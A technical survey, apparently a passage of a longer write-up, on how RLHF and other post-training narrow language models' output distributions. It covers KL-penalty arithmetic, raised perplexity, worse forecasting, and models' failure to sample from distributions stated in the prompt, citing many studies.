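There is good reason to doubt this estimate for longer texts. It uses the average log-probability per token, but the formula needs the log-probability of the whole response. For a one-word answer these are the same. For a reply of 100 tokens, the average is a hundredth of the total, so the effective α is about 0.006 and the exponent at β = 0.1 falls from 6.7 to 1.06, which is almost no sharpening.

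Responses matched on correctness can also differ in other ways. A clear, well-organized explanation may be both more predictable and more helpful, and raters would then be rewarding its clarity. The data show that raters' judgements correlate with probability under a base model, but they are weaker evidence that familiarity itself is the cause. They also don't measure how strongly a particular RLHF run sharpens a particular distribution.

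Typicality bias can't explain every collapse. Raising a distribution to a power keeps the answers in the same order, so the reference model's most likely answer should remain the most likely. But davinci's most likely answer is 42, while text-davinci-002's is 97.

### Doesn't the KL penalty prevent collapse?

The usual objection is that the KL penalty prevents collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) states this as a mathematical result. If the reference model gives every response a nonzero probability, the optimal model does too, because exp(r/β) is never zero. According to the paper, the trained model therefore can't collapse to a deterministic distribution.

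The premise is correct, but a nonzero probability can be very small. In the table above, "no" has a probability of 0.002% at β = 0.1, so a sample of a thousand simulated respondents from this model would almost certainly include nobody who disagreed.

The penalty is also small. Moving from 70/30 to 100/0 gives a KL divergence of ln(1/0.7), or about 0.36 nats, which lowers the objective by 0.036 at β = 0.1. If the more common answer has a reward advantage of 1, always giving it raises the average reward by 0.3, more than eight times the penalty. Complete collapse scores higher than staying at 70/30 whenever the reward gap exceeds about 1.2β.

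For comparison, suppose a developer draws three replies from a model and keeps the one with the highest reward. This common and fairly mild procedure moves the distribution by up to ln 3 − 2/3, or 0.43 nats, which is more than it takes to eliminate the survey's minority.

Wide distributions are harder to collapse. Collapsing 100 equally likely options into one produces a KL divergence of ln 100, about 4.6 nats. If one number between 1 and 100 has a reward advantage of 1 over all the others, its probability at β = 1 rises only from 1% to 2.7%. At β = 0.1, it rises to 99.6%, because the penalty for a full collapse is then only about 0.46, less than the reward gained.

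The KL divergence of a whole training run is harder to relate to a single answer, because it accumulates over all the tokens of a reply. A shift of 0.01 nats per token comes to 2 nats over 200 tokens, which is more than five times the divergence needed to remove the survey's minority answer. Researchers also average the KL value they report over many prompts. A small average can therefore hide complete collapse on a few prompts, and a large one may come mostly from changes in tone and length that don't affect opinions.

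In practice, the coefficient may not be what limits the change. *Conditioning Predictive Models* reports that explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance. A model stopped early never reaches the optimum, so the formula may overstate the collapse. But a stopping threshold of 1 nat per reply would still easily allow a 70/30 answer to become 100/0.

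The penalty can preserve an earlier distortion. If supervised fine-tuning has already turned 70/30 into 95/5 in the reference model, the penalty grows as the model moves back towards 70/30.

### Drift on the way to the optimum

The formula describes only the result of training. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse the training process and argue that reinforcement learning gives frequent answers an extra advantage. A model learns only from the answers it produces, so a common answer gets more updates than a rare one with the same reward.

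In their simplified setting, the log-odds between answers i and j change at the rate p_i × a_i − p_j × a_j. Here p is an answer's current probability and a is its *advantage*, which is its reward minus the model's current average reward. Suppose "yes" has a probability of 63%, "no" has 27%, and the model refuses to answer the other 10% of the time. Both answers have a reward of 1 and a refusal has 0, so the average reward is 0.9 and each answer has an advantage of 0.1. The log-odds of "yes" against "no" then grow at a rate of 0.1 × (0.63 − 0.27) = 0.036, even though both answers have the same reward.

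Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse is inevitable, but by their own equation, the probabilities don't change if all possible outcomes have the same reward, because every advantage is then zero. Their theorem also covers only expected reward, without a KL penalty. They say that the penalty merely opposes the pressure towards collapse, but with it included, the optimum preserves the original odds between equally rewarded answers. Their argument therefore applies to RLHF only when training stops short of that optimum or the penalty is too weak to matter.

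Random sampling can narrow a distribution even when every reward is equal. Huang and colleagues study a model that repeatedly trains on its own outputs, each with a reward of 1. To a first approximation, each probability stays the same on average, but they prove that the expected entropy falls under certain conditions.

In a simplified version of this process, we draw ten answers from a model that says "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30%, then refit the model to those ten. It might now say "yes" 80% or 60% of the time, though the average over many trials is still 70%. If we keep repeating this, some batch will eventually contain only one of the two answers, and the model can never give the other again. About 70% of such models end up always saying "yes", and the rest always say "no". Real training takes much smaller steps, so the drift is far slower. Huang and colleagues also gave every output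 a reward of −1. This penalizes common answers most often, yet their theorem still predicts a fall in expected entropy.

### Sharpening without a reward

Supervised fine-tuning can turn a 70/30 split into 100/0 without any reward signal, because it trains the model to match the example answers. If a prompt appears only once in the training set, the loss is lowest when the model gives its example answer a probability of 1.

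This is true even if the developers picked the example fairly, by asking one random person the survey question and recording the reply. A model that fits this single example perfectly always repeats it. The chance that two independent draws agree, called the *collision probability*, is 1 for such a model and 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58 for the population. With n random respondents instead of one, a model that fits their replies perfectly has an expected collision probability of 0.58 + 0.42/n, which is 0.62 for ten respondents and 0.584 for a hundred.

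The extra 0.42/n comes from chance variation in the sample. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) derive a general version that splits the expected gap into three parts. Variation between training runs and the squared bias of the average run both increase concentration. The third part depends on how the bias lines up with the target and can increase or decrease concentration, so fine-tuning on too little data can leave a model either too varied or too narrow.

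They fine-tuned four small post-trained models on individual people's answers to three large social surveys. Three of the four began with collision probabilities 1.6 to 2.9 times those of the survey data (medians across questions), and with enough data all four came close to a ratio of 1. On programming problems, some models began more varied than human programmers and others less, and fine-tuning moved them all towards the human level. Collision probability, like entropy, is the same for a 30/70 split as for a 70/30 split, but the experiments do show that supervised fine-tuning doesn't inherently remove variety, and that its effect depends on whether the training examples are varied.

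Examples written to train an assistant usually don't match real-world frequencies. Developers choose good answers, often from a small group of writers with a shared style guide, and have no reason to reproduce a real 70/30 split between "yes" and "no". If they also filter by rating, the examples reflect the labelers' preferences. GX-Chen and colleagues interpret such filtering as approximating a target that favours highly rewarded text. Suppose a model answers "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30% of the time, and labelers give top marks to 60% of the "yes" replies but 20% of the "no" replies. If developers keep only the top-rated replies, 87.5% of them will be "yes", and the fine-tuned model will learn that proportion. FeedME filtered model outputs in this way.

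### From trained prompts to other prompts

Each of these formulas applies to a single prompt and assumes that training includes it. Raters seldom compare two replies to a request for a coin flip. For a prompt with no reward, keeping the reference probabilities satisfies the objective. Any change in the model's probabilities on that prompt must come from training on other prompts, which updates the same weights.

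*Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) partly explains how this happens. A model converts each context into a list of numbers, its *features*, and uses them to compute the next token's probabilities. Tomihari compared the features of different texts using cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The average was 0.61 for Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 for Qwen2.5-3B. Because the features overlap so much, part of each update makes the rewarded token more likely in other contexts too, even on different subjects. This part generally makes the model more confident, because the model tends to sample tokens to which it already assigns high probability. Another part of the update is more specific to each context, and the theory doesn't predict how the two balance out for a given pair of prompts.

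Clay and colleagues found that even the direction of the change can depend on which prompts are in the training set. They trained models with random rewards, unrelated to the quality of the response. Every response then has the same average reward, so the formula predicts no change. In their account, training on a narrow set of mathematics problems can reinforce answers that the model already favours and reduce its entropy. Training on a broad mix of prompts increased entropy and made the model less capable. These experiments used artificial rewards rather than human preferences, but they rule out simply extrapolating from the optimum on trained prompts to a model's behaviour elsewhere. Only measuring the models can show whether RLHF on ordinary requests for help changes a survey answer or a coin flip, and by how much.

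## Do post-trained models predict ordinary text and data worse?

In the open model families tested so far, post-training made models worse at predicting human-written text. In 2024, Li and colleagues compared the perplexity of two open base models, Meta's Llama 2 and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo, with that of three post-trained models built from them. They used nine collections of text, including web pages, Wikipedia articles, scientific papers, news and chatbot conversations. The post-trained models consistently had higher perplexity.

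The gap also appeared on BBC news and scientific papers published after the models were built, so it can't come only from base models having memorized some of the web text.

Li and colleagues plot the gaps but don't list the values. *BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) gives exact figures for a similar comparison on about 80 million words from web pages, code, papers, books and Wikipedia. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 had a perplexity of 9.86 per word as a base model and 13.91 as a chat model. The perplexity of the newer OLMo 2, also with 7 billion parameters, rose from 9.80 to 12.76 after post-training that ended with DPO.

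The chat version of Llama 2 gave the actual next word about 29% less probability than the base version did (as a geometric average), and the post-trained version of OLMo 2 gave it 23% less than its base version. The 13-billion-parameter base models in both families had a perplexity of about 8.8, so post-training raised perplexity roughly three to four times as much as nearly doubling the model's size lowered it.

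### Worse even on conversations

Assistants predict web pages worse than their base models do, which isn't surprising, since developers have trained them to write something else. Li and colleagues found that post-trained models were also worse than their base models at predicting three collections of conversations between people and assistants, and one of instructions with answers. If post-training only replaced one target distribution with another, the models should have become better at predicting such conversations.

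RLHF does not reward a model for predicting other people's replies. If ten replies to a question are equally good and equally common, a good predictor gives each a probability of 10%. A model that nearly always writes one of them will predict the other nine badly, even though its own reply is fine. Conversations also contain users' messages, which developers don't usually train an assistant to write, so part of the decline in prediction may come from those.

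Post-trained models do worse on average, but Tjuatja and Neubig found that they predict some phrases typical of dialogue better. The researchers combined a numerical description of each word's context with the probabilities that two models gave the word, then used an algorithm to find groups of similar words that one model predicted clearly better. These gains are consistent with the results on whole conversations, because a model can gain on stock phrases and lose more on everything else.

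Li and colleagues also tried to restore the lost ability by training both the base and the post-trained models a little more on text from each collection, using the ordinary pretraining objective. The post-trained models still had higher perplexity afterwards, even on conversations. This doesn't show that the knowledge was gone, because the base models had the same extra training from a better starting point. A post-trained model could have regained everything it had lost and still had higher perplexity than its base model.

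### Supervised fine-tuning accounts for some of the loss

These comparisons all cover post-training as a whole, not RLHF alone. An earlier study of reading behaviour, *Psychometric Predictive Power of Large Language Models* (Kuribayashi, Oseki and Baldwin, 2023), provides some evidence about the separate stages. It reports perplexities for several pairs of models, including two from the Falcon family whose post-training used supervised fine-tuning rather than RLHF. The table gives its results on the Natural Stories corpus.

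| Model | Post-training | Base perplexity | Post-trained perplexity | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | includes RLHF | 45.2 | 63.7 | 41% |
| Llama 2 13B | includes RLHF | 41.6 | 56.1 | 35% |
| Llama 2 70B | includes RLHF | 37.6 | 52.1 | 38% |
| Falcon 7B | supervised only | 49.6 | 63.0 | 27% |
| Falcon 40B | supervised only | 41.5 | 47.3 | 14% |

(These values are higher than those in *BehaviorBox* partly because the models were given only the current sentence, without the text before it.) Supervised fine-tuning alone can evidently make prediction worse. The larger increases for Llama 2 might come from RLHF, but the two families also differ in their pretraining and in their fine-tuning examples.

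The same study included text-davinci-002 (supervised fine-tuning) and text-davinci-003 (RLHF). The RLHF model's perplexity was 16% higher on Natural Stories and 15% higher on a second corpus. Because the two models share a base model, this comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of RLHF, although their training may have differed in other ways.

The two models also rank in the opposite order on the random-number prompt. Text-davinci-002 predicted ordinary text better, but it was the one that collapsed on 97, so neither test can substitute for the other.

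Newer open models seem to follow the same pattern. Sui (2026), in *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*, gave 28 models the beginnings of professional short stories, many of them from *The New Yorker*. For each model, Sui divided the perplexity of the author's next sentence by the perplexity of a sentence the model had generated. The post-trained model had a higher ratio than its base model in 20 of 22 comparisons.

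This ratio depends on how well the model predicts its own sentences as well as the author's. If its perplexity on the author's sentences stays at 20 while its perplexity on its own falls from 10 to 5, the ratio doubles from 2 to 4, even though the model predicts the author's sentences as well as before. Post-trained models have very low perplexity on their own text, as Li and colleagues also observed, so the ratio is weaker evidence of worse prediction than a plain comparison of perplexities.

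### Overconfidence or a worse ranking?

A higher perplexity can mean that a model has become overconfident, or that it has become worse at ranking continuations by likelihood. Changing the temperature could fix the first problem but not the second.

In the 70/30 survey, a perfect predictor has a perplexity of 1.84. If post-training moves the model to 95/5, perplexity rises to 2.55, but a temperature of about 3.5 restores 70/30. If post-training instead moves the model to 30/70, perplexity rises to 2.59, and no temperature can make "yes" the more likely answer again. At best, raising the temperature flattens the probabilities towards 50/50, where perplexity is 2.00 and the probabilities no longer show which answer is more common.

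The direct way to separate the two would be to tune each model's temperature on one part of the text and compare perplexities on the rest. Li and colleagues instead compared only how the models ranked candidate words, ignoring the size of the probabilities. They used the Shannon game, in which a model guesses the next word, starting with its most likely candidate and moving down its ranking until it is right. The models had to guess the last word of passages from LAMBADA, a set of narrative texts.

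| Llama 2 model | Average wrong guesses | Exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| 7B base | 7.62 | 68.4% |
| 7B post-trained | 9.99 | 56.7% |
| 70B base | 6.18 | 67.6% |
| 70B post-trained | 8.64 | 66.5% |

Temperature doesn't change the order of the candidates, so it can't explain these differences. In the 70-billion-parameter model, post-training hardly affected how often the top guess was right, but the average number of wrong guesses before the right word rose by 40%. The decline was mostly among the less likely candidates, which affect the distribution but not the single best answer. These results come from one model family on one dataset, and a few passages in which the right word ranks very low can change the average a lot.

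Another result counts against simple overconfidence as the explanation. On human-written text, the post-trained Llama 2 models gave a probability above 10⁻⁸ to slightly more tokens than the base models. Their probabilities became much more concentrated only when continuing their own text. But the threshold is so low that this count mainly reflects very unlikely tokens, and a model could be overconfident about its top few candidates while spreading tiny probabilities more widely. The ranking test shows that adjusting the temperature can't undo all of the loss, but it doesn't show how much would remain.

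### Continuing a series of numbers

Prediction can also get worse on data other than prose. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, compared base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. The models continued data series from simulated epidemics, in which cases grow exponentially until a public-health intervention brings them down. Each model was given the first 60 values as numbers without instructions or labels, and produced ten continuations of each series. This format suits base models because it only requires a continuation.

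The metric was the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares the whole forecast distribution with the actual value. For a single-number forecast, it equals the absolute error, so lower is better.

| Steps ahead | Ratio of median errors, post-trained to base: 70B | 405B | Series with at least ten times the error: 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.80 | 1.01 | 0% | 0% |
| 90 | 1.14 | 17.0 | 27% | 51% |
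| 210 | 1.19 | 33.9 | 41% | 63% |

At 16 steps, post-training made little difference. At 210 steps, it made the 70-billion-parameter model's typical forecast only slightly worse but multiplied the error at least tenfold on 41% of the series. It made the larger model's typical forecast much worse too. Merrill and colleagues found that post-training hurt the larger model more, with a statistically significant interaction between size and post-training (p < 0.0001). The larger base model also had about 22 times the average error of the smaller one, leaving out the most extreme series.

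Series that grew in a straight line showed almost none of this. Post-training raised the smaller model's average error by 20% at 210 steps and left the larger model's unchanged.

This probably happens because the models extrapolate the exponential growth and leave too little probability for a downturn. Compounding growth makes these errors enormous, so the share of affected series is a better guide than the size of the errors. The sampling settings may have exaggerated the effect. Both versions ran at a temperature of 0.8, and the software discarded the least likely tokens, which together held roughly 10% of the probability. A modest fall in the probability of a downturn could therefore have removed downturns from the samples altogether.

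Merrill and colleagues warn that they can't attribute the result to RLHF. Their tables label the difference between the two versions "RLHF", but that difference also includes instruction tuning, safety filtering and training on formats. Meta didn't release the intermediate models needed to separate these effects. Merrill and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Gruver and colleagues in which the chat version of Llama 2 forecast numerical series worse than the base version.

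### Predicting how long people take to read a word

People tend to spend longer reading words that are hard to predict from context. Psycholinguists therefore use a model's *surprisal*, the negative log-probability it gives each word, to predict reading times. If post-training made a model's predictions more like a reader's, its surprisals should predict reading times more accurately.

Kuribayashi and colleagues tested this on two sets of reading data by measuring how much adding surprisal improved a statistical model of reading times that already included simpler factors such as word length and frequency. They found no consistent effect of post-training. Among the three Llama 2 pairs and two Falcon pairs, post-training improved the fit in eight of ten comparisons.

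The results differed when Kuribayashi and colleagues used the entropy of the model's probabilities before it processes the word. The fit got worse for all three sizes of Llama 2 on both datasets, but mostly improved for Falcon. They suggest that RLHF might be responsible, but acknowledge that the families differ in other ways.

Reading times are an awkward test of the claim because a model that predicts text better doesn't necessarily predict reading times better. Oh (2023), in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times*, trained base models of different sizes and found that their fit to reading times usually peaked after about two billion tokens of training, then worsened even as the models kept improving at predicting text. *Reverse-Engineering the Reader* (2024) found that tuning models to fit reading times made them worse at predicting the next word.

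Post-trained models have higher perplexity, so they might fit reading times better for the same reason that weaker base models do. To account for this, Kuribayashi and colleagues drew a line through the base models' results. In 32 of 34 cases, the post-trained model fit reading times worse than the line predicted for a base model with the same perplexity, so post-training does more than make a model a weaker predictor.

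### Two results that point the other way

*From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (Mahapatra, 2026) compared four pairs of base and post-trained models, found no statistically significant difference in style, and concluded that post-training doesn't cause the recognizable "AI voice". Mahapatra counted 24 markers, such as headers, bullet points, semicolons and the phrase "delve into", in essays the models wrote in response to 15 prompts, then divided each marker's frequency by its frequency in a large body of human text.

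| Pair | Average ratio, base | Average ratio, post-trained | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 8.1 | 104.6 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.0 | 10.9 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4 | 10.6 | 0.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.9 | 7.0 | 0.46 |

In three of the four pairs, the average more than doubled. The ratios vary so much between markers that even differences this large weren't statistically significant. In the post-trained OLMo 2, headers were about 2,100 times as common as in human text, and that one marker contributes about 87 of the model's average of 104.6. The Mistral pair is also mismatched, because it compares version 0.3 of the base model with version 0.2 of the post-trained one.

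Even a firm finding of no difference wouldn't contradict the perplexity results, because Mahapatra measured what the models write, not how well they predict what people write. The human text was also a general collection rather than essays on the same 15 topics, so even a model that imitated human essayists perfectly would have scored as divergent.

A more relevant exception is *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025), a benchmark of what models know about distributions in real populations. On 94 of its tasks, the post-trained models in every family did as well as or better than their base models, although all of them did poorly. On some tasks, the score rose from zero to above zero. The post-trained models may have understood what those tasks required, but we would also expect such a rise if post-training left knowledge of a distribution intact while making the model worse at predicting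 text.

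## Can a post-trained model draw samples from a distribution it is told to follow?

Post-trained models usually fail to follow a distribution given in the prompt when each draw comes from a separate call. The task looks easier than predicting text because the model doesn't need to have learned the distribution in training. It only has to give each answer the stated probability, and the sampling software then draws an answer using those probabilities.

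### Random numbers and games

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared the 8- and 70-billion-parameter base versions of Llama 3.1 with four post-trained versions of each. One was Meta's own Llama-Instruct. The other three came from successive stages of Tulu 3, an open post-training recipe that applies supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning.

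They asked each model for a random integer from 0 to 10 and collected 1,500 valid answers. The base models' answers were fairly even, with a slight preference for 7. All the post-trained models gave 7 much more often, and Llama-Instruct gave it most of the time. On a chi-squared measure, the post-trained models were roughly ten or more times as far from a uniform distribution as the base models. Post-training seems to have exaggerated a preference that the base models already had, whereas davinci favored 42 and text-davinci-002 favored a different number, 97.

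When the models wrote ten numbers in one reply, the overall frequencies became much more even, and all three 70-billion-parameter Tulu models came closer to uniform than their base model. But the post-trained models rarely repeated a number. For every one of them, the most common number of repeats in a sequence was zero, which happens only about once in 650 tries when ten numbers are drawn fairly from eleven. The base models most often produced three repeats, as a random process does. A sequence without repeats has even frequencies but is easy to predict, since after nine different numbers only two are left for the tenth.

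In the games, models lose points by being predictable. West and Potts had the models play rock-paper-scissors against a program that read the model's probabilities for its next move and played whatever beat the most likely move. They also had the models choose among seven hiding places while a similar program searched the most likely place. The table gives the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost.

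| Player | Rock-paper-scissors, 8B | 70B | Hide-and-seek, 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random | 0 | 0 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Base | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Tulu after SFT | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| Tulu after DPO | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| Tulu, finished | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |
| Llama-Instruct | −36.9 | −50.1 | −13.0 | −38.0 |

The base models did best in every column, though all fell well short of a random player. In the Tulu models, DPO lowered the score in all four columns, by 10 to 36 points, which is some evidence that preference training itself does harm. DPO lowered scores more than supervised fine-tuning did in rock-paper-scissors, but less in hide-and-seek.

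### Original poems and pleasant poems

West and Potts also ran a small poetry contest among the 70-billion-parameter base model, Llama-Instruct and the final Tulu model. Each model wrote five four-line poems on each of four topics, and people compared pairs of poems for originality, pleasantness or overall preference. On every topic, a base-model poem ranked first for originality and a poem from a post-trained model ranked first for pleasantness. Post-trained models also ranked first for overall preference on three of the four topics, and the base model's poems had a median preference rank of 10.5 out of 15.

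Across the poems, preference correlated with pleasantness (0.34) and hardly at all with originality (−0.08). If the raters who supply preference-training data have similar tastes, that training will reward pleasant poems whether or not they are original. But the contest has no target distribution, and choosing the single best poem favours a model whose poems vary a lot. The originality result therefore fits the other findings but adds little evidence about sampling.

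### Why a higher temperature doesn't help

In Jang and colleagues' 70/30 test, GPT-4o always chose the likelier option, A. When they swapped the two probabilities, it chose B in all 200 calls. The model evidently used the instruction to find the likelier option and then chose it every time.

The model did little better when the prompt gave no list of probabilities. Asked for a uniformly random integer from 1 to 100, it returned 42 in 78% of calls. When the prompt ruled out 42, it returned 37 in 52% of calls. It returned 7 in 97% of calls when the range was 1 to 10, and heads in 85% of simulated coin flips.

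The cause is visible in the model's *logits*, the scores from which the software computes each token's probability. If one token's logit is higher than another's by a gap g, the odds between them at temperature T are exp(g/T) to 1. On the 70/30 prompt, A's logit was 14.75 higher than B's, so the odds were about 2.5 million to 1 at a temperature of 1. Odds of 7 to 3 require g/T to equal ln(7/3), or 0.85, so the temperature would have to be about 17. OpenAI's API allows at most 2, and even then B would appear only about once in 1,600 draws. Without the 70/30 instruction the gap was 6.5, so stating the proportions made A even more likely.

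Removing the limit wouldn't solve the problem, because each target needs a different temperature. A 50/30/20 target would need a temperature of about 7 to get the right odds between its top two answers, and no finite temperature gives the right odds for a 50/50 target if the two logits differ. High temperatures also produce nonsense, as janus found. West and Potts raised the temperature of their 8-billion-parameter post-trained models until each one's next-token entropy was at least as high as the base model's. Even then, the post-trained models' numbers were further from uniform than the base model's.

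In some errors, the model favors the less likely outcome. When Arabi and colleagues told the post-trained version of Qwen2.5-1.5B to flip a coin that lands heads 0.5% of the time, it gave heads a probability of 68%, whereas a model that had collapsed onto the most likely outcome would have answered tails. Across 100 targets of other kinds, using the right answer to choose the best temperature for each target removed only 19% of this model's error.

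### Base models miss the targets too

To test whether post-training causes the failure, Jang and colleagues compared three base models with their post-trained versions on five target distributions. Two of the targets, a fair coin and the integers 1 to 5, were uniform. The table shows the TV distance for each of the other three and the mean across all five. The last two columns are scores for two hypothetical models, one that ignores the stated proportions and chooses every option equally often, and one that always gives the most likely answer.

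| Target (%) | Llama 3.1 8B, base → post-trained | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Equal shares | Always the likeliest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70/30 | 0.15 → 0.02 | 0.03 → 0.30 | 0.08 → 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 40/10/0/10/40 | 0.33 → 0.35 | 0.37 → 0.73 | 0.30 → 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 50/20/10/10/10 | 0.30 → 0.45 | 0.32 → 0.49 | 0.36 → 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Mean of all five | 0.19 → 0.34 | 0.20 → 0.45 | 0.20 → 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.54 |

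Post-training raised the mean error in all three model families, and a second run with a different random seed gave the same ordering. The post-trained Qwen model got exactly the same score as a model that always gives the most likely answer.

But the base models also followed the targets poorly. Their mean errors were slightly higher than the 0.18 that a model would get by always giving equal shares. All three did better than equal shares on the 70/30 target, so they make some use of the stated proportions, but none did better on the 50/20/10/10/10 target. The post-trained Llama's error on 70/30 was 0.02, much lower than its base model's 0.15.

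The base models' advantage therefore comes largely from spreading their answers widely, which happens to suit uniform targets. West and Potts's number task and both of their games also reward a uniform spread, so the same caution applies there. These experiments are good evidence that post-training concentrates a model's answers, but weaker evidence that base models can sample from whatever distribution a prompt specifies.

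The comparison also suggests that RLHF is not the only cause. Mistral's mean error more than doubled after post-training that, according to public descriptions, used supervised fine-tuning without RLHF. In OLMo 2, whose developers released the intermediate models, the error rose at every stage.

Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, found a similar contrast in newer models. They measured the probability each model gave to each digit from 0 to 9 when asked for a uniform draw. The post-trained OLMo 3 7B gave 69% of its probability to the digit 3, while its base model gave no digit more than 14%. The TV distance from uniform, calculated from these probabilities, is 0.65 for the post-trained model and 0.11 for the base model. For Qwen3-8B, the distances are 0.77 and 0.12. Gu and colleagues had switched off the post-trained models' usual reasoning before answering,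 so these figures describe immediate answers.

### Describing a distribution is easier than drawing from it

Jang and colleagues tried eight prompts that asked GPT-4o for one draw per call. Some described the bias in its earlier answers, named the problem as mode collapse, or included 20 example draws in the right proportions. The mean TV distance over the five targets was 0.52 with a plain request and 0.43 with the best of the eight prompts. The distance fell to 0.03 when they asked for the whole distribution in one reply, either as a list of 20 draws or as percentages.

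One of the failed prompts asked the model to follow a standard sampling algorithm. For the 70/30 target, the model had to make up a number between 0 and 1, then answer A if it was below 0.7 and B otherwise. GPT-4o applied the rule correctly in every call, but its numbers all fell between 0.23 and 0.65, so it always answered A.

In the successful lists of 20, the model was describing the distribution by composing an example of it, rather than drawing items at random. When it writes a list, it can see the earlier items and choose the next one so that the totals match the distribution. Ten separate requests for a list produced the items in nearly the same order each time, and the coin-flip lists tended to alternate between heads and tails. When Jang and colleagues shortened the list to a single item, the error went back up to between 0.30 and 0.60.

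Post-training didn't damage the ability to sample from a given distribution in the one pair of models tested. The post-trained Llama 3.1 8B wrote lists closer to the target distribution than its base model did for four of the five targets, and its largest error was 0.10, compared with the base model's 0.17.

### When the prompt doesn't give the proportions

A model that is given "70% A, 30% B" and writes "70% A, 30% B" may only be copying, so its success doesn't show that it has learned any real-world distribution, or even that it can calculate one. The Qwen model in Arabi and colleagues' study usually identified the right type of distribution and parameters. But the probabilities it wrote for individual outcomes were as inaccurate as its draws, with a median TV distance of 0.71. This model was very small, and larger ones may calculate better.

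A prompt that tests whether a model knows a distribution can't state that distribution. Jang and colleagues took 100 questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans, each with five ordered answers. They described 100 imaginary respondents to GPT-4o by race, sex, age, education, income and party, collected one answer from each, and combined the answers. The resulting distributions were on average 0.46 away from the real survey results in total variation (TV) distance. When the researchers instead asked GPT-4o for the percentages in a single request, without imaginary respondents, the average distance was 0.22. Three smaller open models also did better when asked for the percentages than when simulating respondents.

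The choice of imaginary respondents doesn't explain the difference. When Jang and colleagues based them on people who had actually answered each question, the distance from the survey was 0.48. Even on the 25 questions that GPT-4o described least accurately, its description was closer to the survey (0.34) than its simulated respondents were (0.49).

The simulated respondents were too consistent. In a smaller test of 100 respondent-question pairs, GPT-4o gave the same answer in all 50 repeats for 57 pairs. Each respondent was described by six demographic facts, which fit many people who disagree with each other, so the answers should vary even if one real person's might not. Shuffling the answer options and rewording the question between calls lowered the error on the full set of questions from 0.46 to 0.36.

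This is better evidence of knowledge than the 70/30 test, although GPT-4o's training data may have included some of Pew's published results. The survey test didn't include a base model, so it doesn't show whether post-training made the simulated answers worse or the descriptions better.

### Frontier models, reasoning and code

More capable models still struggle to sample from a distribution they are told to follow. Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, tested 11 post-trained models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 15 distributions. They made 1,000 separate calls for each distribution and used a statistical test to check whether the samples matched it. Ten models failed on every distribution, and the other passed only on a 70/30 choice.

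With 1,000 draws, a model can fail this test by being only about four percentage points off on a 70/30 choice, but most of the errors were much larger. For two outcomes, the distance Zhao and colleagues report equals TV distance, and eight of the 11 models scored between 0.27 and 0.32, about what a model gets by always giving the likelier outcome. When the models wrote all 1,000 draws in one reply, none scored above 0.16. Even so, the median model passed on only 7% of the 15 distributions in this format, and the best passed on 40%.

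Recent models also differ widely. In Jang and colleagues' test with integers from 1 to 100, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 47 in all 200 calls. GPT-5.4 gave 59 different numbers, and its most common answer, 73, came up in only 11% of calls. Its answers still weren't uniform, but they were far less concentrated than GPT-4o's. Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Jang and colleagues could compare these models with their base versions, so the results show that the failure persists but not what causes it.

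Reasoning before answering helps some models a little. Gu and colleagues found that, with reasoning off, Qwen3 always answered 42 when asked for a number from 1 to 100. With reasoning on, Qwen3 and Gemini still failed every test on three simple distributions. Their written reasoning described the target distribution correctly, but their final answers clustered around a few values.

Running code makes the task trivial if the code is right. The Gemini models wrote a short Python program that called a standard random-number function, which computes its output from a starting value called the *seed*. The programs didn't set a seed, and the system that ran them apparently started from the same state each time, so separate calls kept returning the same result. Gu and colleagues then added an instruction to take the seed from the current time. Gemini 3.0 Pro followed it and sampled correctly, but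 Gemini 2.5 models sometimes left out the line that set the seed.

The models did much better when the prompt supplied a random number between 0 and 1. Given 0.639 and a list of seven colours, Qwen3-32B multiplied 0.639 by 7, rounded the result down to 4 and picked the colour at that position, counting from zero. Qwen3 models with at least 8 billion parameters passed the statistical tests this way for uniform digits and a bell curve. A supplied random number turns each call into a problem with one correct answer, so a model that always gives its best answer can still produce the right distribution over many calls.

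### Is the test fair?

A model can follow the distribution even though the calls are independent and it has no record of its earlier answers. If it gives A a probability of 0.7 each time, the sampling software will produce the right mix, and the post-trained Llama came within 0.02 of that probability. Independence is more of an obstacle for a model that reasons first, because it may settle on an answer in its written reasoning before the software samples the final token.

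A stronger objection is that the model has given users what they asked for. If someone wants one random number, 42 works as well as any other. A is also a sensible reply to a request for A with 70% probability, since the user will see only one reply.

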